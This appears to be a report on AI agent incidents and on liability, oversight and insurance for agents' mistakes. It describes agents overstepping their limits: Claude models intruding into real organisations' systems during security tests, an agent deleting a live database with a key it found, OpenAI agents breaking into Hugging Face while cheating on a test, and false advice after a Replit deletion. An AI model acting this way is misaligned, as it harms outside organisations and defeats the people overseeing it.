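Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The company reported a fourth incident in September. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The models also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products, which the company says is normal in such tests.

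People therefore made the first error by giving the models a false description of their surroundings. The models then saw evidence that the systems were real, discounted it and carried on. In its September assessment, Anthropic called this behaviour misaligned and the pursuit of the tasks reckless, but found no attempt at concealment. The intrusions affected organisations that had no part in the tests.

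Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access for a test, so a mistaken connection can't explain that case.

### Causes of the mistakes and causes of the damage

Most of the cases have more than one cause:

| Case | Compounded error | Unfamiliar situation | Excessive permissions | Missing backups |
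|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Little sign of a long chain | Unclear | Yes | Partly: only the off-site copies survived |
| Replit | Yes: false advice followed the deletion | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Project Vend and later shops | Yes, in the order records | Yes, as with the onion contract | Mostly no | Not relevant |
| Agents of Chaos | In some incidents | Partly: a tool was missing | Yes | Apparently, for the mail setup |
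| Security tests | Yes: the models kept relying on a false description | Possibly | Yes: internet access | Not relevant |

Excessive permissions and missing backups largely determine how much damage an agent's mistake does, though they don't explain why the agent makes it. With a narrower token, the PocketOS agent might still have tried to delete the volume, but Railway would have rejected the command. Crane would have had only a failed task to investigate on Friday afternoon, with no incident to report publicly.

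The evidence about the mistakes themselves is less clear. Credential mismatches are common and were almost certainly covered in a coding model's training, so unfamiliarity is a weak explanation for the PocketOS deletion. Crane describes a routine task and one very bad decision, not a long build-up of small errors. The deletion looks more like the occasional failures on very short tasks that METR recorded for the same model, Claude Opus 4.6.

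Errors that compound slowly may be more common than these cases suggest, because a company will notice a deleted database within hours but may never notice that it overpaid a supplier by $1,840.

### Whether a person or a script could have done the same

Many software engineers see the PocketOS incident as an ordinary failure of access management, the practice of giving each user and program only the permissions it needs. One reply in sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, blamed Crane for leaving a key to his live system in a stray file. genxjamerican (2026) wrote in *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be* that Crane, in his account, holds everyone responsible except himself. ServiceNow blames the architecture rather than the model, but it sells software for controlling agents.

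Another Railway customer had made nearly the same mistake 11 days before the PocketOS incident. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes using the same command to delete one of two conflicting volumes, then finding that it held the live data. The customer wrote "I deleted" and mentioned no agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. PocketOS, however, got its data back from off-site copies, which suggests that a customer's chance of recovery may have depended on who at Railway heard about the problem.

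This objection is convincing when it comes to prevention. A confirmation step, a delayed deletion or a separate development database protects against damage by people, scripts and agents alike. Railway and Replit both added such protections afterwards.

It is less convincing as a complete explanation. A script would have stopped at the credential error unless someone had programmed it to search other files for a key. A person might have found the key, but would probably have wondered whether it was meant for this purpose. Companies often give employees more access than a task requires because they rely on that hesitation. Abdelwahab similarly writes that the link between instructions and actions is looser for an agent than for a person. Giving an agent the same permissions as a person can therefore be riskier, even if agents make no more mistakes overall.

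Access management also has little to do with the shop. The onion contract and the refunds came from decisions about purchases and customers, which were part of the agents' job. Taking those decisions away would have prevented the mistakes but removed much of the reason for having an agent run the shop. The wage offer was different because the agent had no authority to hire anyone.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

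Shapira and colleagues state that they wanted to establish that certain vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate how often agents fail. One well-documented case is enough to show that a vulnerability exists. The PocketOS case shows that an agent may use a key it finds in an unrelated file, and that a written rule may not stop it.

Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of times nothing went wrong, which hardly anyone publishes. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, but people rarely post about a credential mismatch that an agent fixed properly. If one coding session in a million destroyed a database, a tool with ten million sessions a month would cause about ten such incidents every month. Failures also go unreported, since most companies have little reason to publicise them. The number of public cases therefore can't show whether agents are more or less dangerous than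 employees.

Anthropic's security tests are a rare exception, because the company reported how many transcripts it searched. Its agents first searched 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and they missed one of the four incidents. A broader search of 481 million transcripts found no others, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Four incidents amount to about one in 35,000 transcripts in the first search, or one in 120 million in the second. A company would want to know how often a model intrudes when it has a real connection and believes it is in a simulation. Neither figure measures that, and to calculate it Anthropic would have to count the tests that were actually online and gave the model a real system to enter. Since the first search missed an incident, the second may have too.

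METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. It can also read transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents happened, so it can look for tests in which a model noticed that a system was real and stopped.

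## Statutes and court rulings on who is liable for an agent's mistake

An AI agent is not a legal person. It can't own money, owe a debt or be a defendant, so nobody can sue the software that paid $18,400 for $16,560 worth of boxes. Someone else may still be liable, just as a company that runs a forklift may have to pay for a wall the forklift knocks down.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's mistake. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. A page linked from the same answer ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.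 Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

Lawyers often cite the case, but it carries little authority. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and Hedley (2024) called the tribunal's analysis rather superficial in an email to other academic lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may have been a simple scripted program. The tribunal therefore rejected the "separate entity" argument without testing it on a system known to choose its own actions.

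### The payment as the company's own act

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that 49 states have adopted, sets contract rules for automated dealings in the US. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a person reviewing them. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party the contract would bind. UETA's official commentary treats the program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The statute's drafters foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and they left the courts room to adapt.

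If a company gives an agent access to its payment system and tells it to pay what the company owes, the $18,400 payment is therefore very likely the company's own. The bank followed a valid instruction, so it would normally owe nothing. But the company overpaid the supplier by $1,840, and the law of restitution generally lets a mistaken payer recover the money, even a careless one, a point English judges settled in *Kelly v Solari* in 1841. The supplier's main defence would be that it had changed its position in good faith, for example by spending money it would otherwise have kept. In most cases the supplier would presumably issue a credit. The right to recover the money is of little use if the supplier has gone bankrupt or the company never notices the mistake.

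A contract at the wrong price is harder to undo, because the law of mistake often depends on what the other side knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held that a cryptocurrency exchange had no right to reverse trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault on the exchange. The judges decided what the winning side knew by looking at what its programmer had in mind when he wrote the software. That works for a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, but a language model has no programmer who chose the price. The trial judge had expressly left artificial intelligence for another case.

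The supplier merger scenario, in which an invoice arrives with a new bank account, also has a precedent. In *Beau Townsend Ford v Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer had sent about $736,000 for 20 vehicles to a fraudster who had hacked the seller's email. A US federal appeals court held that who bears the loss should depend on which dealer had been better placed to prevent the fraud, and sent the case back for trial. If a company's agent paid the new account without anyone calling the supplier's old number to check, the company would probably be in the same position as if a clerk had made the payment.

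### Borrowing from the law of agency

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and can bind the principal by doing so. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, only a person can be an agent, and programs are instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that nobody anticipated, its user faces the same consequences as if any other instrument had malfunctioned.

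In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is liable for inaccuracies in summaries its staff write, and it is bound by a contract its human representative signs. If using software excused the company, it would have a reason to replace employees with software just to escape liability.

The tool view and the agency view agree about the overpayment, but they can differ when an agent goes beyond its instructions. A human representative who exceeds his authority usually binds the company only if the company gave outsiders reason to believe he had it, which lawyers call apparent authority. When Anthropic's shopkeeping agent offered an employee a job as a security officer, it had no power to hire, and the employee presumably knew the shop was an experiment. Anthropic would probably not be bound under either view,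 although under the tool view the offer was a message from Anthropic, and a court would ask whether a reasonable reader would have taken it seriously.

The analogy is also imperfect because software cannot be sued. When a human representative misleads an outsider, the outsider or the employer can sometimes sue the representative, although suing a clerk is seldom worthwhile.

### Negligence and losses of money alone

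An injured person who has no contract with the defendant usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* summarises the state's existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. A company that gave an agent access to a live database and kept no usable backup would have trouble showing that it took ordinary care.

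A claim can still fail because of the kind of loss involved. US law recognises no general duty to avoid causing others purely financial loss, meaning lost money without injury or damage to property. In Germany, section 823(1) of the Civil Code protects life, health, property and similar rights, but not wealth as such. An overpaid invoice is a purely financial loss, as are most losses from mistakes in a finance department. Contract claims are the main exception. Negligent misrepresentation is another, which is why Moffatt could recover.

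Suppose a traveller arrived to collect a car on the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion, found that the rental company had no record of her booking, and paid for a taxi. She could claim the fare from the rental company under her contract. Suing PocketOS would be much harder, and suing the model's developer harder still. This gap predates AI. Judges have long limited such claims because one careless act can cost a very large number of people a little money.

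### Product liability and its exclusions

Product liability law lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer, and in the EU they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and developers remain liable for defects in the updates they control. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider how any ability to keep learning affects it.

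Several of its rules would help someone trying to find a fault in a long trajectory. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The company that overpaid for its boxes can't claim under these rules, because only natural persons can. They can claim only for injury, for damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or for the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A private person whose agent wiped the family photographs could therefore have a claim, but a European company in PocketOS's position would not, because it used its database professionally.

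American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbot expressed. Even when software counts as a product, US courts generally reject product liability claims if the only loss is money, so the buyer has to rely on its contract with the seller.

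### German courts on AI summaries

The most detailed reasoning about liability for an AI system's output comes from Germany. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) dates the best-known ruling to 12 June, but the judgment itself (LG München I, 2026) is dated 28 May. Two related publishing companies had complained about the AI summaries that Google displayed above its search results. Searching for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's own autocomplete suggested, produced an affirmative answer that described subscription traps. The system had mixed in information about other companies, and none of the linked pages connected those companies with the publishers.

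Under German law, a search engine that only lists other people's pages has to act once someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich judges held that the summary was different because it was Google's own statement. It answered the question in new words and contained claims that weren't in any of the sources. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms. An order to stop doesn't require fault, so it didn't matter whether Google had been careless.

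Google replied that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a user's chance to check a statement doesn't normally free whoever made it from liability. They also reasoned that the lenient rule for search engines could create an accountability gap. The publishers couldn't sue the linked websites, which had never made the accusation, so they might have had nobody to sue. The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, but did not award damages.

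*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists three earlier German rulings that support the same conclusion and calls the pattern convergence. A Berlin decision described in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026) is an exception. The judges rejected claims about AI search results because users understand the results as summaries of other people's websites. The latest ruling, from Aachen, is described in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* ("Google is liable for AI Mode"; Pfitzer, 2026). Google's AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor, and Google declined to act when he complained.

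| Court | Date | Basis of the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | 10 September 2025 | Competition law | Liability possible in principle |
| Hamburg | 23 September 2025 | Personality rights | Rights apply to a chatbot's invention |
| Hamm (higher court) | 12 May 2026 | Unfair competition | Similar duty; appeal allowed to the Federal Court of Justice |
| Munich | 28 May 2026 | A company's personality rights | Google directly liable |
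| Berlin | 1 June 2026 | Trade marks and unfair competition | Claims rejected |
| Aachen | Reported 15 October 2026 | False statements about a person | Google ordered to stop |

The Berlin case involved different claims, so the two approaches may be compatible. The Federal Court of Justice can address part of the question in the Hamm appeal. Elsewhere, warnings to users have counted for more. In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had carried warnings about errors and the journalist who received the false statement hadn't believed it.

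All these cases are about false statements, but agents also take actions. Google both built and ran its system, so the Munich court didn't have to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer. The court's point about control of the algorithms would even help a deployer that had only rented someone else's model.

### The defence that California abolished

California has ruled out the Air Canada argument by statute. Since 1 January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from claiming as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* includes agents, since it covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Labour unions supported the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology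 industry group TechNet opposed it.

The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow but targeted. It creates no new liability, so a claimant still has to prove negligence or a defect. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A deployer can't argue that the agent deleted the database on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion and that the hosting company should have asked for confirmation. The foreseeability argument uses much the same facts as the abolished defence, so how much AB 316 changes will depend on how strictly judges distinguish between the two.

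### The Federal Trade Commission's position

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, set out a similar view on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson argued that nobody asks what to do about a tool when it does what someone told it to do. He thinks it is too early for new laws and regards human-sounding language about agents as an attempt to shield companies. Gebru and Bender made the same complaint about calling models "runaway", and Brinsa (2026) makes it about "rogue" in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*.

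Ferguson added that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers from the speech that companies will in practice need logs of who authorised each task, with what permissions and limits. The speech is not binding, but the FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR that reportedly covers the incidents in which agents left their test environments, so the position may soon be tested.

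The tool argument fits the invoice well, because the company told its agent to pay suppliers and it paid one. It fits the security incidents less well. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July while trying to cheat on a test, which surprised the people who built them. A company may be liable when its tool does something nobody asked for, but usually because the company was careless, and then it matters again whether the harm was foreseeable. Individual victims also can't rely on the FTC Act, because it doesn't let private parties sue.

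Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who access a computer intentionally. Intent is usually plain when an employee breaks into another company's system, but there may be none when an agent does so and no person wanted it to. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, wrote in August that no one could yet say who was liable for such a break-in. That fairly describes the hacking statutes but is too sweeping for civil claims, since the victim can still sue for negligence.

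### European oversight duties and a withdrawn directive

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but does little to compensate people harmed by it. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. The list of high-risk uses omits paying suppliers but includes decisions about dismissing workers, so the Act would cover a European counterpart of Luna, the AI shop manager that dismissed an employee for lateness.

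These duties won't apply until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Munich court also noted that the Act itself gives people affected by AI only the right to complain to a regulator, though they keep any rights they have under other laws.

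The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make compensation easier to obtain. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty of care, courts could sometimes have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. Unlike the product liability rules, the proposal covered claims by companies and any kind of loss that national law recognised. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. European businesses harmed by somebody else's agent therefore still depend on national law and usually bear the ordinary burden of proof.

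### Dividing the loss between companies

The PocketOS deletion involved Anthropic's model, Cursor's scaffold, the founder's stray token and Railway's deletion command. No leading case divides a loss among the parties responsible for such components. The closest US authority is *Mobley v Workday*, a discrimination case against a supplier of hiring software. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the claim proceed on the theory that employers had delegated their screening to Workday, which made the company, rather than its software, their agent. A supplier that takes over a customer's decisions may therefore share the customer's liability. The ruling didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated.

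The division of fault between developer and deployer matters less to outsiders than to the companies themselves. Suppose an agent that controls warehouse machinery destroys $10,000 of a customer's goods, and a California jury assigns 70% of the fault to the deployer and 30% to the developer. Under California's rules for economic damages, the customer can collect the full $10,000 from either company, and the two must then divide the loss between themselves. If the goods had belonged to the deployer, it could recover at most $3,000 from the developer, and perhaps nothing if their contract excluded such claims. A company that uses an agent for its own business is usually in this second position.

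### Proving the cause

Weinstock, a Harvard lecturer whom Farrar interviewed, describes a person giving a task to an agent that distributes the work among thousands of subagents. By the end, no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. This is a serious obstacle to a claim against the developer, because the claimant has to show that a defect in the model caused the loss, rather than a bad instruction or a misleading database. Opposing experts may well disagree. Even outside litigation, two experts who sorted 40 failed trajectories for Wang and colleagues reached only moderate to good agreement. The obstacle is smaller in a claim against the deployer, because if every step came from the deployer's own tool, it may not matter much which one was wrong.

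For tasks that an agent repeats often, statistics could replace a reconstruction of each mistake. Suppose a faulty update raises the share of wrong payments from 2% to 5%, and every payment that would have gone wrong without the update still does. The update then accounts for three in five wrong payments, so it is 60% likely to have caused any particular one. That meets the usual civil standard of more likely than not. A claimant can meet this standard only if the update more than doubles the error rate. If the share rises only from 2% to 3%, the probability is one third and every claim fails, even though the update caused a third of the wrong payments.

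US courts have used this doubling test in cases about drugs and toxic substances. The test requires a measured error rate from before the change. A finance department with thousands of invoices could have one, but a company that has lost its only production database once could not.

### What counts as foreseeable

Negligence usually requires that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, but not the exact sequence of events. Few people would have predicted how PocketOS's agent got from a login problem to a deleted volume. But each published failure makes it harder to claim that similar harm was unforeseeable. After the Replit case in July 2025, a company could hardly argue that it had no reason to expect a coding agent to delete live data.

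This gives companies another reason to keep failures quiet. The defence is also strongest against the first victim of a new kind of failure, who may have done nothing to deserve being worse off than later victims.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers were debating this problem long before today's agents existed. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the principle that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough. He argued that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can do this with a machine that learns from experience, so society has to give up such machines or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of what they do. Unlike the machines Matthias had in mind, today's agents mostly don't change their parameters while they work, but nobody can fully predict them either.

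In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four questions: who is to blame, whether anyone can explain what happened, whether officials can account for it to the public, and whether the people who build and use these systems feel obliged to prevent harm. Compensation alone does not resolve any of these questions.

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Daniel Tigard, 2021) takes the other side, arguing that our ordinary practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Schneier and Ferguson make the legal version of this case. The law supports them in that it often holds people liable without finding them at fault. The Munich court did not have to find Google at fault to order it to stop, and a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defect it took every care to avoid. Matthias's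 principle is a plausible account of blame, but the law has never made it a general condition of liability.

The case for relying on existing law is strong when an identifiable company runs the agent. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which Farrar describes, told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips. Although nobody at City Hall had written that answer, the Harvard group that includes Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain considers liability easy to assign in this case. Their proposal borrows from medieval English law on animals and sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can answer for them. It classes a chatbot like the city's as a Pomeranian, whose owner pays for the harm it causes. Systems that set priorities in an emergency room are pit bulls, which need stricter rules but still have owners. Freely copied open models are foxes,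 which are mostly tolerated although no single organisation controls them.

The group's hardest category is the wolf, a dangerous system that nobody controls. Their example is a future network of agents that earns its own money and creates more agents. If its makers lost control of it before it did any damage, there might be no deployer to sue, and the makers would argue that they couldn't have foreseen the damage. No business process resembles this today. A company's payment agent has an owner with a bank account, and the gaps in the law on financial loss and proof matter more in practice.

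### Making the agent a legal person

One proposal is to give agents legal personality, which already allows companies to own property and appear in court. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider treating the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused. Each robot could have had a fund or insurance behind it, and a victim could have brought a claim against the robot without working out whether the developer or the deployer was at fault.

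More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, partly because manufacturers could use the new status to avoid responsibility. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant (2017) develop this objection in *Of, for, and by the people*. An agent has only the money that someone gives it. If a company endowed its payment agent with $50,000 and the agent sent $400,000 to a fraudster, whoever was owed the other $350,000 might have nobody to sue. Companies could then move their riskiest work to the agents with the least money. Companies already do something similar with thinly funded subsidiaries, but a subsidiary has human directors who can be sued or imprisoned.

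The legal scholar Lawrence Solum suggested in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) that insurance could address the concern that an AI couldn't pay damages. But lawmakers can instead require the deployer to buy insurance, which gives victims the same compensation and keeps liability with a defendant who can change how the agent works. The European Parliament dropped the idea of AI personhood in 2020, when it called for any reform to start from the position that AI systems have no legal personality. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

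## How businesses limit agents' autonomy, and whether liability is the reason

The law usually holds the deployer liable for an agent's mistakes, which gives a company a reason to keep a person in charge. But a company would also want a person in charge of an unreliable agent if it faced no liability, because it would still lose money from mistakes such as overpaying a supplier by $1,840.

### How far agents go before a person steps in

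Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of the 86 respondents who described systems in production or pilot use, 60 answered a question about autonomy. Among those 60, 68% said their agent took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% said it took fewer than five. With a limit of four steps, the invoice agent could look up the invoice, the order, the deliveries and past payments, but a person would have to step in before it worked out the debt.

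The interviewed teams also restricted what an agent could do within those steps. Sixteen of the 20 fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks, and it decides only how to do each part. Another agent investigates faults in live software but can't change anything, so it writes reports for engineers. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

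The best models those teams used were Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, so companies may well allow more steps today. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives somewhat newer figures, based on 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's API. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000.

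These percentages are rough because Claude did the classifying, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying data by hand. A customer may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The sample consists of single calls, so agents that make many calls count for more. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and no more than a few percent were for finance.

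The companies that build the strongest models still keep people involved in their own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research while humans remain involved. About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of its research and development work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. The companies counted different things, so the figures don't show that Anthropic's agents have more freedom than Google's.

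Google both develops and deploys these agents, and a bad change to an experiment mostly wastes Google's own time and computing power. Liability to outsiders is therefore unlikely to be the reason for most of the human involvement there, though it could matter for code that ends up in products.

### What practitioners give as reasons

In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 29 people with deployed systems ranked five kinds of challenge in building and running agents. Eleven of them (38%) put technical performance first, a category that includes reliability. Five (17%) put compliance and user trust first, and one (3%) chose the category that includes "clarifying who is liable for agentic decisions".

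This is weaker support for unreliability as the main obstacle than it first appears. The survey asked what makes agents hard to build, not why a person has to approve their work, and the category that mentions liability also covers bias and explainability. Most respondents were people who build agents, and a general counsel or finance director might have answered differently. The sample also leaves out the companies where liability mattered most, those whose lawyers stopped an agent before it reached a pilot.

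In the interviews, teams gave technical reasons for their step limits, consistent with the survey. They cited the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the agent's plans and the need for a quick response. Several had found that agents made more mistakes as tasks became more complex, and they often responded by adding human verification.

Teams were more restrictive with agents that deal with outsiders, however, often requiring approval at critical steps. Many first released an agent internally, where mistakes do less harm and someone can correct them quickly. Just over half of the deployed agents in the survey mainly served employees. Fear of lawsuits could explain this caution, but so could fear of losing customers.

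### What the deployer can recover from its vendor

A deployer that has to pay for an agent's mistake usually can't pass the loss to the company that sold it the model, because the contract prevents it. The 2025 standard commercial terms of OpenAI and Anthropic capped each side's liability at roughly what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months, with some exceptions, and ruled out claims for lost profits. They also made customers responsible for deciding where the model's output needs human review.

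Suppose a company pays $24,000 a year for a model, and its agent sends $400,000 to a fraudster posing as a merged supplier. Even if the company proved that a defect in the model caused the payment, such a cap would limit its claim to $24,000, or 6% of the loss. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. Both vendors also promise to defend business customers against certain copyright claims, which shows that they will accept a legal risk they think they can estimate, but that promise doesn't cover a wrong payment.

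### Insurance against an agent's mistakes

The deployer may also hope that its insurer will cover the loss. A commercial general liability policy, the standard cover for American businesses, pays when the business injures someone, damages their property or commits certain other wrongs against them, such as defamation. Many policies long had no terms about AI, so they covered a loss that involved AI like any other. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are now adding explicit terms, which more often exclude AI losses than cover them.

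The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the analytics company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many insurers adopt. Its new exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. One of them, *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of 'generative artificial intelligence'" from policies on products and completed work. The form defines generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, including code. The language model inside any agent fits that definition. A second form excludes only personal and advertising injury, the part of a policy that covers defamation. The broadest form excludes all of these harms, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a notice from an association of insurance agents.

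The words "arising out of" could cover many claims. *What construction companies should know*, an alert from the insurance broker Gallagher, warns that the broadest form may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. Suppose a builder's AI agent orders bolts that are too weak, the site manager fails to notice, and a balcony collapses and injures people. The builder would normally expect its policy to cover the injuries, but an insurer using this form could refuse to pay because an agent chose the bolts.

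The new forms don't change coverage for the overpaid invoice, because general liability policies never covered purely financial losses and no liability policy pays for a company's own mistaken spending. Claims by customers who lose money usually fall under professional or technology errors-and-omissions policies. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that these policies, along with cyber insurance and directors and officers insurance, may still cover losses involving AI.

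Some insurers have excluded AI from these other kinds of policy too. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a policy that rules out any claim "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI. If PocketOS had held such a policy, it could have expected no help with claims from the car rental companies whose bookings disappeared. Haynes Boone advises policyholders to negotiate, and the standard forms are optional, so two companies running the same agent can have very different coverage. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have gone from "discussing to implementing" the exclusions.

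A few insurers do cover poor performance by AI systems. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, which covers legal claims and other losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The insurer needs an initial measurement of the tool's performance to judge whether it has got worse. If an agent handles 95% of invoices correctly in the initial assessment and later drops to 85%, the insured company may have a claim, whereas an agent that handled 85% correctly from the start would show no decline.

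Insurance also can't make an unreliable agent cheap to run. If an agent causes a $100,000 loss once in 10,000 cases, the insurer has to charge more than $10 a case to stay in business. The policy protects the company from a sudden large bill, but the company still pays for the agent's errors through the premium.

### When dropping review pays

Suppose it costs $5 to have a person review a payment, and an error costs $400 to find and put right. Let e be the share of payments the agent gets wrong. A reviewer who catches everything saves the company $400 × e on each payment, so review is worth its cost when

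400 × e > 5, or e > 1.25%.

For a finance department with 2,000 invoices a month, reviewing all of them costs $10,000. If the agent gets 5% wrong, the 100 errors would cost $40,000, so review saves a net $30,000. If it gets 1% wrong, the 20 errors would cost $8,000, so the company saves $2,000 by dropping review.

Real reviewers miss some errors, and the company may bear more or less than the full $400. If the reviewer catches a share c of errors and each error costs the company L, the break-even error rate is 5 / (c × L).

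| Situation | Dropping review pays if the error rate is below |
|---|---|
| The reviewer catches every error, and each costs the company $400 | 1.25% |
| The reviewer catches 70% of errors | 1.8% |
| The reviewer catches half of them | 2.5% |
| Outsiders bear $300 of the $400 | 5% |
| Legal costs raise the company's loss to $1,000 | 0.5% |

A company has more reason to drop review when the reviewer does poor work, because it pays $5 for less protection. Improving the review might be a better response.

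Liability matters most for mistakes that harm people outside the company. In the row where outsiders bear most of the loss, a company with a 3% error rate saves $5 a payment by dropping review and loses only $3, so it will drop review. But the errors also cost suppliers and customers $9 a payment. If the law made the company pay the whole $12, it would keep the reviewer. When an agent overpays a supplier, by contrast, the company already bears the loss, whether or not anyone sues.

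Rare large losses change the answer more than anything in the table. Suppose one payment in 10,000 sends $100,000 to a fraudster. This adds an expected loss of $10 to every payment, so a reviewer who catches these cases is worth the $5 it costs even if the agent never makes an ordinary mistake. A company would also struggle to show that such losses are rare enough to ignore. To justify dropping review, they would have to occur in fewer than one in 20,000 payments, and the company would need about 60,000 payments without a case to be 95% confident of that. At 2,000 invoices a month this takes two and a half years, and the company will probably have changed models several times by then.

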